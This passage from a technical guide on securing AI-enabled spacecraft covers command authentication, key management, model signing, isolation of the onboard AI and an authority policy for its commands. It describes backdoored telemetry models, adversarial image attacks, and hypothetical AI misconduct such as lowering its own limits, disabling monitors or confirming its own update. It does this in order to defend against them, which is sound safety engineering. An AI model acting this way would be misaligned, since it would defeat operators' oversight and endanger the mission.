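CCSDS recommends authentication alone as the baseline for telecommands, although authenticated encryption gives more protection. AES-GCM, the usual algorithm for authenticated encryption, needs an *initialization vector*, an extra input that the sender must never repeat under the same key. CCSDS warns that mismanaging this input can make the protection useless. A control centre could repeat it by restoring a server from an old backup, which would set the server's counter back to an earlier value. CMAC, an authentication-only algorithm, needs no such input. After the same mistake, the spacecraft would only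 reject frames until the operators corrected the counter.

Confidentiality still matters for an AI mission, because uploaded goals can reveal what a customer wants to photograph and which limits the scheduler works under. A NASA mission with propulsion must encrypt. Other operators with sensitive goals should also use authenticated encryption if they can guarantee that the counter never goes backwards. A small team that cannot guarantee this is safer with authentication alone.

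### Keys for a short mission and a long one

Thummala and colleagues describe two extremes of key management, which they treat as incompatible architectures that are each reasonable for their mission. Engineers load a shared 128-bit key onto a CubeSat before launch, store it in ordinary rewritable memory and never change it. A navigation satellite has dedicated security hardware, a hierarchy of keys, backups and regular updates from several ground stations over fifteen years.

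The fixed key saves computation and staff time, and attackers have little time to steal it if the satellite flies for only a year. But if someone copies the key from a laptop in the first month, the operator cannot lock the thief out. Every employee who has ever had access to the key could also use it to break in until the mission ends.

CCSDS supports three ways to supply new keys. Engineers can load every key for the mission before launch. They can instead load a few master keys and later upload new encrypted *session keys*, which protect daily traffic. Or the spacecraft can compute session keys from a master key and a number that operators send; the number need not be secret.

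Even a CubeSat probably has enough memory for the first method. A new 256-bit key every month for three years takes 36 keys, or 1,152 bytes, and the operator switches keys by changing the index in the security header. Monthly changes limit the damage when one key leaks, but not when someone steals the whole list from the control centre. With uploaded keys there is no such list to steal, but a thief who gets the master key can decrypt each new session key. The master key therefore belongs in separate hardware that the daily command software cannot read.

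Engineers call the upload of new keys *over-the-air rekeying*. ESA's *Protect OTAR Key Management Service* (2022) requires a security protocol such as SDLS to protect all rekeying traffic. The software must also track each key's status. LeoDOS's *Module key*, which documents an open-source implementation, lists four states: pre-active, active, deactivated and destroyed. Operators should confirm that the spacecraft accepts commands under the new key before they destroy the old one.

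Thummala and colleagues point out that operators can sometimes update keys or algorithms in flight but can't replace the security hardware. A satellite on a fifteen-year mission may therefore have to withstand advances in code-breaking, perhaps including quantum computers, with the hardware it had at launch.

In a constellation, using a separate key for every pair of satellites requires 15 keys for six satellites and 4,950 for 100. A single shared key is simpler, but an attacker who extracts it from one satellite can send commands to all the others. For large constellations, CCSDS suggests considering security at a higher layer than the individual link. If several satellites share a security association, the authentication code should also cover the spacecraft identifier, so that nobody can redirect a command meant for one satellite to another.

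### When radiation changes a key, a counter or a flag

A charged particle that passes through a memory chip can flip a stored bit. This may spoil one pixel in an image, but in security data it can lock out the operator or let in an attacker.

If a bit flips in a key, the spacecraft computes the wrong code for every frame and rejects all commands that use that key. To the operators, this looks much like an attack or a mistake in their own key table.

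A flipped bit in the stored sequence number can make the spacecraft reject the operator's frames, and in some cases also accept an attacker's recordings. If a high bit of the stored value 4,121 from the example above changes from 0 to 1, the value may jump to 1,052,697, and the spacecraft rejects the operator's frames as old. The operator can fix this by reading the stored value in telemetry and moving the ground counter past it. But if the bit worth 4,096 changes from 1 to 0, the value falls to 25. With a window of 50, the spacecraft then rejects the operator's next frame, number 4,122, and accepts an attacker's recordings of frames 26 to 75. Instead of lowering the ground counter to match, the operator should restore the onboard value over a separate association or switch to a new key, which makes the recordings useless.

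The most dangerous bit to corrupt is one that turns authentication off. CCSDS reports that spaceflight projects often ask for a *clear mode*, which bypasses the security functions. It advises against this mode but accepts that for a civilian mission, a broken command link may be a greater risk than a forged command. A telecommand or fault protection can activate the mode, so a spacecraft that relaxes its checks in safe mode may have such a switch by design. If the switch is a single bit in memory, one particle can flip it, and the spacecraft will then accept commands from anyone who knows the command format.

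There is so little of this data that protecting it takes little extra memory or processing. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits. The spacecraft can also keep three copies of each key and counter, take a majority vote and regularly rewrite any copy that differs. The authentication setting should be a long pattern, perhaps 16 bits, and the software should read exactly one value as "off" and every other value, including a damaged one, as "on".

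A power failure during an update can corrupt a counter. Savchenko recommends storing successive versions of the counter, each with a checksum, and starting from the newest valid one after a reboot. The spacecraft should save a received frame's sequence number before it executes the command. Otherwise, a power cut between the two steps would let an attacker replay a command that the spacecraft had already carried out.

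If all this fails, operators can use what CCSDS calls a *recovery association*, a spare security association reserved for emergencies. Its keys stay in permanent memory, where no command can erase, reload or revoke them. This makes the association reliable, but the operator can never revoke a stolen recovery key. The ground copy of the keys should therefore stay offline, in a safe that takes two people to open.

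### Who may send a command from the ground

These protections apply to a command only after someone has created it. NASA's standard advises missions to "protect the integrity of the command generation process" but does not explain how. SDLS does not stop an intruder who sends commands from inside the trusted network, as happened with KA-SAT. The measures below apply general security practice to a satellite control centre.

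No single account should be able to write a command, approve it, change the command database and manage the keys. Then an intruder who steals a planner's password can propose an engine burn but not send the command. A small company may not have four people for these roles, but it can at least keep the keys away from the people and programs that write commands.

**Two people should approve each critical command.** Critical commands include burns, software uploads, changes to the AI's limits and key changes. The system should tie both approvals to the exact bytes of the command, so that any later change cancels them, and should send the command to the encryption unit only if both approvals are valid. On a spacecraft with separate ARM and FIRE commands, a different person can approve each one. Since a pass lasts under 12 minutes, staff should approve planned commands before it begins. For emergencies,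 the operator needs a procedure that two people on call can complete in time. Requiring two approvals for every routine imaging command would probably make things worse, because people soon stop reading what they approve.

Staff choose commands by name, and a command database translates each name into the bits that the spacecraft executes. If an intruder swaps two entries, staff may approve "camera off" while the system sends a thruster command with a valid authentication code. A second approver won't catch the swap if both people see the same false label. The operator should protect the database by signing each version, requiring a second person for every change, and decoding outgoing commands on a separate computer with its own copy, so that the approvers can see what the bits will do.

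**A ground-based AI planner should have its own account, with fewer permissions than an engineer's.** The account should let it submit plans but not approve them, edit the database or reach the keys. If the planner runs under an engineer's account, it gains all of the engineer's permissions, and operators can't tell from the logs whether the planner or the engineer acted. A separate program should hold the planner's password, because a language model that can read its password may reveal it to someone who plants instructions in its input.

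The operator can extend this separation to the spacecraft. CCSDS allows several security associations within one telecommand channel. If the AI's plans travel under their own association and key, the flight software can distinguish them from the operators' commands and accept a shorter list of commands from the AI. Operators can also deactivate that association without losing their own access. The control centre must still send only the AI's plans under that association. The flight software has to enforce the list because SDLS doesn't include access control.

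### A valid command can still be a bad one

Authentication with a shared key doesn't identify the person who sent a command, so only the control centre's logs can do that. Authentication also doesn't show whether a command is wise. If an AI planner misreads a battery's charge and an engineer approves its plan, the spacecraft will authenticate the commands, carry them out and drain the battery.

Commands from an onboard AI bypass even this check. Hivemind's commands in the August test originated on the satellite, so there was no uplink for SDLS to protect. NASA defines the command stack as starting with transmission at the operations centre, so a command that originates on board appears to fall outside the main requirement. Engineers could add an authentication code to the connection between the AI's computer and the flight software. This would stop another payload from impersonating the AI,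 but it wouldn't catch the AI's own mistakes, because those commands would also carry a valid code.

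## Protect the AI's software, model updates and sensor data

A valid authentication code on the AI's commands proves which computer sent them, but an intruder may control that computer. Engineers should therefore assume the AI may already be compromised and limit what it can reach on the spacecraft. They should also control who can change its model and plan for false sensor measurements.

### Confine the AI's software

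The scheduler on the Earth-observation satellite in the threat table needs to read the battery charge, the orbit, the attitude and its goals. It only needs to write a queue of proposed commands for the flight software. *Least privilege* means giving it that access and no more. It should not be able to write to its own model file, its settings, its limits, the log of its actions or any key. If it then tries to lower its battery reserve to take more images, the attempt will fail because the reserve is stored in memory that it cannot change.

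The sample requirements in SPARTA point the same way. The Aerospace Corporation asks for an isolation boundary between mission-critical functions and the rest, and for no information to flow between partitioned programs unless the system explicitly permits it. It counts fault management among the critical functions, so fault protection and the AI belong on opposite sides of the boundary. Engineers can build that boundary in several ways, and each leaves something shared:

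| Boundary | What it separates | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The files, processes and network connections that the AI can see | The operating system's core (the kernel), which the AI shares with other programs |
| Memory partition | Each program's memory; hardware blocks writes outside it | Processor time, and any device that can write to memory without going through the processor |
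| Time partition | Processor time, in fixed slices, so a runaway model cannot starve the control loop | Memory, unless engineers partition that too |
| Separate processor | Computation, memory and crashes | The power supply, the data bus and heat |
| One-way data path | The return direction, because one end can only send and the other can only receive | The truth of the data: false readings pass as easily as real ones |

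A container is useful for packaging the AI with its libraries and for limiting the effects of accidents. On its own, it is a weak barrier against a hostile program, because one flaw in the kernel can let the program out. A separate processor with its own power switch is a much stronger barrier, and operators can cut its power with an essential telecommand. But if that processor shares a data bus with the thruster, the bus hardware must also discard any message from the AI that is not a proposal.

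One-way links suit telemetry. The flight software sends readings to the AI's computer, and nothing can come back. In shadow mode, this confines the AI completely if the recorder is also on the receiving side. An AI with command authority needs a return path, which should be a second, narrow link that accepts only fixed-format messages. A command number and a few numerical parameters are enough. The link should be unable to carry free text, files or code.

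Partitions don't limit energy use. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024) warn that an attacker could make an onboard AI repeat needless computations until it drains the spacecraft's power. The simplest protection is a current limiter and a temperature cut-off on the AI's computer, both outside the AI's control.

### Know where the model came from

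A signature on a model shows who approved it. If someone has poisoned the training data, honest engineers will sign the poisoned model, and tests may not detect the poisoning.

A competition that ESA ran in 2025 shows how hard it is to find a backdoor in a trained model. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers trained a clean network on 14 years of real telemetry from an ESA mission, then made 45 poisoned copies by training it further. Each copy had a different trigger, a pattern in the telemetry that made the network forecast the same pattern again. The organisers had to poison only a thirtieth of the data. Without its trigger, a poisoned network behaved almost exactly like the clean one, so monitoring its accuracy would not reveal the backdoor. Kotowski and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, false forecasts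 could repeatedly send a spacecraft into safe mode.

Participants had to reconstruct the triggers, and their score was the average error as a fraction of each trigger's range. A blank answer scored 0.173, and only half of the 217 teams did better. The winner scored 0.044, with reconstructions close to the true patterns. The teams had the clean network and knew the trigger's length and how the network would respond to it, all of which a real auditor might lack. The winner also assumed that a person had designed the triggers and would have chosen simple shapes such as steps and waves. The competition ran offline on three telemetry channels, but operators should still keep the clean parent of every model so that an auditor can compare the model with it.

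Keeping poisoned data out is easier than finding its effects later. The Aerospace Corporation considers poisoned models very difficult to fix and recommends checking data before training, by hand and with statistics. Engineers should also keep a *provenance record* for each model that lists the source and fingerprint of every dataset, the people who changed it, the training code and settings, the parent model and the test results. A second engineer should be able to rebuild the model from this record and get the same behaviour. A controller trained in simulation, like InnoCube's, gets its data from the simulator, so the simulator needs the same protection as flight software.

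A buyer of a commercial component may get no record of what the model was trained on, and nobody else outside the supplier would know. The buyer then has to rely on confining the component and limiting its authority.

### Sign the model so that the spacecraft can check it

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key, $sk$, offline on the ground and computes

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{settings} \,\|\, \text{version} \,\|\, \text{spacecraft ID})\big),$$

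where $H$ is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. The spacecraft needs only the public key to check the signature $\sigma$. Anyone who reads the satellite's memory can learn the public key but cannot sign a model with it. This is an advantage over the shared keys on the command link, where both ends hold the same secret.

The signature covers the version number to stop an attacker from loading an old model with a known flaw, and the spacecraft identifier to prevent the use of a model meant for a sister satellite. It also covers the settings, because a sound network will give wrong commands if its inputs are scaled incorrectly.

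A checksum can't replace the signature, because an attacker can recompute the checksum, as with a command frame. The Aerospace Corporation wants more than one check before a spacecraft accepts new software, but calls a digital signature "ideal but not explicitly required". For an AI model, it is sensible to require one. An intruder in the control centre can get a file past the link's authentication, so the signing key should be kept where that intruder cannot reach it.

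*Secure boot* extends the signature check to everything that runs. Code in permanent memory verifies the program that starts the computer, which verifies the flight software, which verifies the AI's software and model. Each stage runs the next only if the signature is valid. The flight software must be able to start even if the AI's signature is invalid, or one damaged model file could disable the satellite.

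### How long an upload takes

The slow uplink that delays software patches also limits how quickly operators can replace a model. The small satellite that Thummala and colleagues describe receives 9.6 kilobits per second for 600 seconds a day, which is at most $9{,}600 \times 600 / 8 = 720{,}000$ bytes, or 0.72 megabytes. A 50-megabyte model would therefore take $50/0.72$, or about 70 days, to upload. That size is realistic, because the network in ESA's competition has 12.7 million weights, which fill 51 megabytes at four bytes each. Many onboard networks are smaller. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) rebuilt a network with 1.3 million weights that was designed for ESA's PhiSat-1 satellite to discard cloudy images before they use up the downlink.

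| Network | Weights | Approximate size | Shortest upload at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InnoCube's attitude controller | 11,000 | 44 kilobytes | 37 seconds |
| Cloud detector | 1.3 million | 5 megabytes | 7 days |
| Telemetry forecaster | 12.7 million | 51 megabytes | 71 days |

Real uploads take longer because headers, repeated frames and ordinary commands use the same link. If the model gets half of each pass, the upload takes 140 days instead of 70. Storing each weight in one byte instead of four cuts the file from 50 megabytes to 12.5 and the 70-day upload to about 17 days. But rounding the weights changes the network's outputs, so engineers have to test the rounded version. If they retrained only a few layers, they can also save time by sending only the weights that changed.

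An operator who finds a backdoor in a 50-megabyte model would therefore need ten weeks to upload a replacement, but only one command to switch back to an older model already on board. For a satellite with a slow link, memory for a second model is probably more valuable than any method of speeding up the upload.

### From upload to rollback

A safe update leaves the running model untouched until the new one has passed every check:

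1. **Release.** Two people approve the model and its provenance record. A computer that is not connected to the control centre's network signs it.
2. **Staging.** The flight software writes the file, piece by piece, into a spare memory bank. Each piece has a number and a hash, so a broken pass costs one piece and not the whole upload.
3. **Verification.** The flight software checks the signature over the complete file, the version and the spacecraft identifier. It then runs the model on a fixed set of inputs and compares the outputs with those computed on the ground. A mismatch can reveal a fault in the onboard hardware or an incompatible library.
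4. **Trial run.** The new model runs in shadow mode beside the old one, and operators compare the proposals of both over several days.
5. **Activation.** Operators switch models with a separate command during a pass. A timer in the flight software restores the old model unless they confirm the new one within a set period, perhaps 24 hours.
6. **Rollback.** The old model stays on board until the new one has a record of good service.

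The timer has to allow for the 4.2 hours operators may need to respond, plus one or two missed passes. It must not depend on the AI, which could otherwise confirm its own update. Rollback also needs an exception to the rule against old versions. The flight software should accept only one earlier model, the last one operators confirmed.

A trial run can reveal errors such as reversed signs or impossible plans, but it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the trigger may not appear during the trial. Checking signatures does not reveal backdoors either.

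Thummala and colleagues list dual memory banks, staged activation and rollback timers among operators' precautions for flight software, but note that these use scarce memory and that some low-cost spacecraft lack them. Small satellites typically run a single software image and replace all of it at once, and a failed replacement can leave the satellite unable to start. Designers can avoid much of this danger by storing the AI model as a separate file, but they must decide to do so before launch.

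As a fallback, the spacecraft can always restart from what the Aerospace Corporation calls a "gold" image, which is authenticated software stored in memory that no command can modify. The gold image doesn't need to include an AI model, but it must keep authentication switched on so that an attacker gains nothing by forcing the spacecraft to restart from it.

### Tell radiation damage from tampering

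The signature check at startup doesn't protect weights once they are in working memory, where a charged particle can flip a bit. The effect depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.05 is stored in the usual 32-bit format, flipping the least significant bit changes it by about four billionths. Flipping the most significant bit of its exponent turns it into $1.7\times10^{37}$, which can outweigh every other number in the network.

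*Machine Learning in Space* surveys how radiation affects onboard models, and *ESupNNet* proposes a network design that detects errors that radiation causes in the weights.

 *Machine Learning in Space* (2024) and *ESupNNet* (2026) both deal with accidental errors, though, and an attacker can change weights too.

A hash of the weights in memory reveals either kind of change but not its cause. To find the cause, the flight software can compare the damaged weights with the protected copy and record which bits differ:

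| Evidence | Points to radiation | Points to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | One bit or a small cluster, at random places | Many weights, or a whole layer |
| Timing | A solar storm or a crossing of the radiation belts | A recent upload, login or unexplained command |
| Other memory | Error counts rise elsewhere too | Only the model or its settings changed |
| Stored fingerprint | No longer matches the model | Someone has replaced it to match the altered model |
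| After a reload | The fault does not return | The same change returns |

None of these signs is conclusive. A worn-out memory cell can also produce the same error after every reload, and an attacker who can choose which bit to change may need to change only one. The spacecraft can act before it knows the cause, because the first response is the same either way. It should stop using the model, reload the signed copy and save the differences for operators on the ground. If the change returns, the AI should stay off until operators have examined it.

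A particle can corrupt an intermediate result during a calculation without changing the weights. The error spoils one output and then disappears, so only a check on the output can catch it.

### One false measurement can mislead the AI and its safeguards

An intact model still gives bad commands if its inputs are false. The AI and the rules meant to restrain it usually depend on the same state estimate, which combines measurements from sources such as satellite navigation, star trackers and gyroscopes. One false source can therefore cause the AI to give a bad command and the rules to allow it.

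Suppose a rule requires the camera to point at least 30° from the Sun. The rule can only test the estimated angle $\hat\theta$. If the estimate is never wrong by more than $e$, the true angle satisfies

$$\theta \ge \hat\theta - e,$$

so the rule has to demand $30° + e$ to keep the camera safe. With an ordinary error of 1°, a limit of 31° is enough. But if an attacker shifts the attitude estimate by 25°, a camera that points 10° from the Sun appears to point 35° away. The AI proposes the turn, the rule approves it, and the Sun destroys the detector. A simple light sensor beside the lens, wired directly to the shutter, would prevent this because it doesn't use the estimate.

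Fault protection can cause harm when it acts on false sensor data. Thummala and colleagues describe how a false report of overheating could switch off the heaters and freeze the batteries, and how a false report of a full battery could stop it from charging. An attacker could also trigger needless switches to backup units or hide a real fault. Thummala and colleagues add that conservative design already guards against many such failures, and that a spacecraft can tolerate small deviations within its margins.

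False data can come from outside the spacecraft, such as fake navigation signals, or from inside, through a compromised sensor or another payload on the data bus. Authenticating messages on the bus stops a payload from posing as a sensor, but it doesn't protect against fake navigation signals, because the genuine receiver sends the false position with a valid authentication code.

*Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* (Shigol, Peled and colleagues, 2026) rates telemetry-based fault detection and anti-jamming control as especially vulnerable among satellite uses of machine learning. The ratings are based on published work, not new experiments, so they are more useful for setting priorities than for estimating risk.

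### Attacks on spacecraft vision

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Spacecraft that approach other satellites are an obvious target, because they may navigate using a camera and a neural network that estimates their position relative to the other satellite.

Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023) tested such an attack in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*. ESA funded the work at what is now City St George's, University of London. They simulated a spacecraft approaching the satellite Jason-1 from 60 metres to 10 metres. A convolutional neural network estimated Jason-1's relative position and attitude from each camera frame, with average errors on test images of 0.49 metres in position and 0.68° in attitude. The attack used knowledge of the network to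 make small pixel changes that increased its error.

The strongest attacks made the simulated spacecraft miss its target position from all six starting distances when they lasted 20 frames, while the faintest never caused a miss. Results at intermediate strengths were erratic. Attacks lasting 20 frames succeeded from five of the six distances at a strength of 0.05, but from only two at 0.1. The individual outcomes are therefore poor guides to how often an attack would work. The simulated guidance was also very simple. A real spacecraft would normally combine the camera's estimates with a model of its own motion, which should reduce the effect of a short attack.

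Wang and colleagues then built a detector. For each image, it calculates SHAP values, which measure how much each of 1,000 internal features contributed to each of the network's nine outputs. A second neural network uses these values to classify the image as attacked or not. Because the detector examines how the network produced an estimate, it can look for signs of an attack even when the estimate looks normal.

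| Setting | Images | Reported accuracy | Accuracy at the faintest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Three computer-generated approaches | 99.21% | 96.94% to 99.02% |
| Laboratory | Camera images of a one-ninth-scale model | 96.29% | 90.44% |
| Flight | None | None | None |

The simple averages of the detailed results are 99.52% and 97.78%, slightly higher than the reported ones. City St George's, University of London, describes the laboratory pictures as "real-world test imagery". The team took them with a real camera, but then replaced the background with black and added the attack digitally.

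These percentages also combine missed attacks with false alarms, which Wang and colleagues don't report separately. Attacks would be far rarer in orbit than in the tests, so false alarms matter more there. If 1% of clean frames set off the detector, a camera taking one frame a second would produce 36 false alarms an hour.

**Attacks from the ground.** A physical attack only requires putting something in the camera's view, whereas changing pixels digitally requires access to the image between the camera and the network. An attacker with that access may have simpler ways to cause harm, unless the access is limited to the camera. Du and colleagues designed a pattern of exterior paints that made their cloud detector label a clear scene as cloudy. A satellite that discards cloudy images would then never send that scene to the ground. They tested the pattern only by digitally inserting it into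 satellite images, not by painting it on a real surface and photographing it from orbit.

Physical tests of related attacks have had conflicting results. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) reports that patterns placed in real scenes fooled a car detector, with success depending on light, weather and distance, and calls the threat realistic. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) found printed patterns "entirely ineffective" in a desert. Painted patterns therefore belong in the threat model of an imaging satellite, but should rank well below stolen credentials.

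**Attacks from inside the flight software.** In 2024 experiments, Thummala and colleagues ran malicious code in a simulation that used NASA's flight software framework. The code added noise to footage of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, and a crater detector stopped finding craters. In a second test, the code changed a training setting and retrained a navigation model, whose error measure rose to around $10^{25}$. Both attacks were crude, and a basic check would detect an error that large. But they show why an onboard AI should not be able to retrain itself without the same approvals that an uploaded model needs.

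### How well the defences hold up

A **cross-check between independent sensors** compares two measurements $z_1$ and $z_2$ of the same quantity and raises an alarm if

$$|z_1 - z_2| > 3\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their normal errors. Suppose the approaching spacecraft also carries a laser rangefinder accurate to 0.1 metres. If the camera's normal error is about 0.5 metres, the alarm sounds at a difference of roughly 1.5 metres. An attacker who knows this can still shift the camera's estimate by a little less than that, which is more than the 1-metre tolerance in the simulated approach. The cross-check limits the damage but doesn't make the camera accurate enough to trust at close range, so the spacecraft should rely on the rangefinder there. The sensors also have to fail differently. Two cameras that feed the same network can fall for the same image.

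**Physical plausibility tests** reject measurements that the laws of motion or energy rule out. A battery can't gain charge while the satellite is in the Earth's shadow, and solar panels that produce at most 20 watts can't add more than 5 watt-hours in 15 minutes. If the spacecraft approaches its target at no more than 1 metre per second, a range estimate that jumps 3 metres in one second is false. An attacker who knows the limit can stay below it by shifting the estimate half a metre per second, which adds up to 5 metres in ten seconds. Plausibility tests therefore work best alongside a cross-check, which would catch the growing error and limit its total size.

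In **adversarial training**, engineers add inputs altered by attacks to the training data so that the network learns to respond to them correctly. Shigol and colleagues recommend it for satellites. It helps most against attacks that resemble the training examples, and it can reduce accuracy on normal inputs. If a new kind of attack appears after launch, engineers have to retrain the model, take it through the whole update procedure and wait for the uplink.

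**Learned attack detectors** are the least certain defense against a capable attacker. Wang and colleagues trained and tested their detector on the same type of attack and did not test an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could search for a change that misleads the vision network without alerting the detector, and researchers have defeated many published detectors on Earth this way. Keeping the design secret helps only until someone steals the file. Physical limits and independent sensors are more dependable, because an attacker who knows about them still has to stay within the limits and match the sensors' readings.

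A detector can still give a useful warning if engineers restrict what its output can do. They may let an alarm make the spacecraft more cautious, but they should never let the absence of one override a failed cross-check. An attacker may also set off the detector on purpose to interrupt an approach, so the response to an alarm should be one the spacecraft can repeat, such as backing away to a safe distance while it has propellant to spare.

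## Specify which commands the AI may issue

An AI with accurate sensors and a model no one has tampered with can still issue the wrong command. The harm this causes depends on which commands the flight software accepts from the AI. Before launch, engineers should write an *authority policy* that lists the commands the AI may issue and the conditions on each. Thummala and colleagues argue that designers should treat onboard autonomy as a security-critical subsystem with explicit limits on its authority, but they leave each mission to set those limits. A *command checker*, which is fixed software outside the AI, enforces the policy by accepting, rejecting or holding each command the AI proposes.

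### Sort the commands into four classes

Specifying which commands the AI may issue starts with the complete command database, including commands that nobody expects the AI to use. Some commands are dangerous because of what they trigger later. ECSS counts a telecommand that loads an onboard schedule as a single function, however many telecommands the schedule contains, so a routine "load schedule" command can schedule a thruster burn. Commands that start a stored procedure or write to memory have the same problem.

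Engineers then rate each command by its worst effect. They should assume it is sent with the worst parameters at the worst moment and repeated without limit, because an intruder or an overreaching agent may do this. ECSS offers a usable scale that separates temporary from permanent degradation, and *locally critical* functions, whose misuse harms only the function itself, from mission-critical ones. The rating should also record whether operators could undo the damage and how long they would have to act. For example, a camera left running drains the battery over hours, but the Sun can ruin its detector long before the next pass.

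These ratings put each command into one of four classes:

| Class | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | No parameter, timing or repetition does lasting harm. | Reorder images for downlink |
| Allowed within bounds | Harm is possible, but fixed limits keep it recoverable until operators can respond. | Turn the satellite |
| Allowed after ground approval | Harm may be permanent or hard to bound, and the decision can wait for a pass. | Fire the thruster |
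| Forbidden to the AI | The command removes a protection, widens the AI's authority or has no use in its task. | Change a limit |

Any command missing from the list is forbidden, including any added by a later software update. Burns to avoid a collision are hard to place on the list because they can do permanent harm but may not be able to wait for the next ground station pass.

### Six kinds of bound

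The French space agency CNES tried out bounded authority on DEMETER, a research satellite at about 700 km that corrected its own orbit. Lamy, Julien and Flamenbaum, in *Four Year Experience of Operational Implementation of Autonomous Orbit Control*, count 219 manoeuvres between April 2005 and August 2009. Conventional algorithms calculated them, so the record is evidence about bounds and says little about learned models. The satellite's routine mode in 2005 had an example of every kind of bound:

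| Kind of bound | What it limits | On DEMETER |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter range | The size of one command | A velocity change of at most 11 mm/s |
| Spacecraft state | The conditions in which the command may run | A burn only within 500 metres of the expected position along the track |
| Time window | When it may run | Slots one orbit long, on Wednesdays and Sundays |
| Rate | How often it may run | At most two burns a week |
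| Cumulative budget | The total over a period | 22 mm/s a week, which follows from the size and rate limits |
| Expiry | How long the permission lasts | At most six slots uploaded at a time, enough for three weeks |

The 500-metre limit applied to the result of a burn. The satellite had to stay within that distance of its nominal position so that ground antennas could find it at the next pass. CNES later set a clearer state bound when it prohibited burns while the Moon dazzled the star tracker.

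The cap on burn size had the same origin. Lamy, Charmeau and colleagues explain in *Experiment of Autonomous Orbit Control on the DEMETER Satellite* that the control centre did not know the exact size of each burn and might have lost the satellite after a large one. The cap alone was not enough, because even an 11 mm/s burn carries a satellite 500 metres off in a little over four hours, so CNES also placed the slots close to ground station passes.

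Two software faults on DEMETER show why the limits of each allowed range need to be chosen carefully. One program rounded the duration of a very short burn down to zero and sent the zero to the GPS receiver, which treated it as endless thrust. The receiver's position estimate diverged, and the manoeuvre software rejected the data and stopped calculating burns until operators reset the receiver two days later. A parameter range should therefore exclude any value with a special meaning. In 2009, a leap-year mistake put the wrong year into the burn commands. A checker should reject any command dated outside the current window, because the command might otherwise wait in a queue and run a year late. According to Lamy and colleagues, neither fault had serious consequences.

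A false sensor reading can disable a state bound. Rate limits and budgets depend only on command counts, and expiry depends only on a clock, so all three still work when the battery reading is wrong, as long as the AI can't reset the counters and a restart doesn't erase them.

### Separate arm and execute commands

ECSS requires separate arm and execute commands for every mission-critical function. NASA's *SWE-134*, a requirement for safety-critical and mission-critical software, prohibits any single software event or action from initiating an identified hazard. It also requires the software to check prerequisites before it runs a safety-critical command and to reject commands that arrive in a hazardous order.

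Requiring one command to arm a thruster and another to fire it protects well against a slip, such as an operator picking the wrong line in a menu. It does little against an AI that can issue both commands, because whatever led the AI to order the burn will also lead it to arm the thruster. The two commands therefore need different senders. Operators can arm the thruster during a pass, and the AI can then choose the best moment to fire within the permitted window.

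DEMETER's platform had a block of this kind, which kept autonomous burns out of the execution queue until operators authorised them. In April 2005 it stopped the first burn that was due. CNES had configured the software to continue if a burn did not happen, so it kept calculating, and the first real burn followed four days later. An onboard AI should also be able to continue after a command is rejected. If it plans as though every command succeeds, one rejection could make all its later plans wrong.

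The arm command should specify the burn's direction, maximum size and time window, and should lapse after one burn. Otherwise, the AI could get approval for a tiny correction and use it for a large one.

### Keep limits, keys and monitors out of the AI's reach

An AI that is permitted to change its own battery threshold and to take images can lower the threshold, then take an image that the original threshold would have forbidden. Reviewers should therefore check what the AI can do with any sequence of permitted commands, as well as with each command alone.

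A spacecraft built to ECSS rules must let the ground update the thresholds that autonomous functions use and switch off any fault protection function except passive hardware such as fuses. Operators need these commands to deal with a failed sensor, but an AI that could issue them could disable the monitor that was about to stop it. If it also had the operators' keys, it could send commands in their name and completely bypass the policy that limits its own commands.

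The same protection should cover stored values that other software relies on. SPARTA describes an attacker who alters values in the propulsion subsystem so that automated routines over-correct and waste propellant. An AI with write access to those values could cause a burn without issuing a burn command.

ECSS requires every telecommand packet to identify its source, which lets the checker apply different rules to the AI and the operators. But ECSS treats the ground as the source of anything released from the onboard schedule. If the AI can write to that schedule, its commands may be labelled as the operators'. The AI therefore needs a separate queue that labels its commands as coming from the AI.

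Operators must also be able to switch the AI off and keep it off. Under ECSS, an autonomous function that the ground disables in normal operation stays disabled until the ground enables it again. For an AI, engineers should extend this rule to every mode and every restart.

### A worked policy for one imaging satellite

The policy below is an example for the fictional satellite in the threat table, and its numbers are not recommendations. The satellite orbits at 500 km, circling the Earth every 95 minutes, and its operators need up to 4.2 hours to respond to an unexpected event. They now let the scheduler propose small burns, but it still can't fire the thruster without approval.

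| Command | Worst effect | Class | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder images for downlink | An urgent image arrives late | Allowed | None |
| Take an image | The battery runs flat | Within bounds | 2 minutes each; 5 in any 95 minutes; charge at least 65% |
| Turn the satellite | The Sun destroys the detector | Within bounds | Camera at least 31° from the Sun throughout the turn; at most 1° per second |
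| Switch on the image transmitter | The battery runs flat | Within bounds | Only over listed stations; 12 minutes in any 95 minutes; charge at least 65% |
| Delete an image | A customer loses a picture | Within bounds | Only images the ground has confirmed receiving; 50 a day |
| Fire the thruster | A collision or a useless orbit | After ground approval | 1 cm/s per burn; 2 cm/s in any 7 days; one burn per approval, within 12 hours |
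| Store a new command sequence | The sequence hides a forbidden command | After ground approval | Two people check every command in it; approval lapses after 7 days |
| Change a limit, key or monitor, or write to memory | The AI escapes all other bounds | Forbidden | None needed |

The two-person check on stored sequences follows a sample requirement in SPARTA for multi-factor authorisation, which can take the form of a two-person rule.

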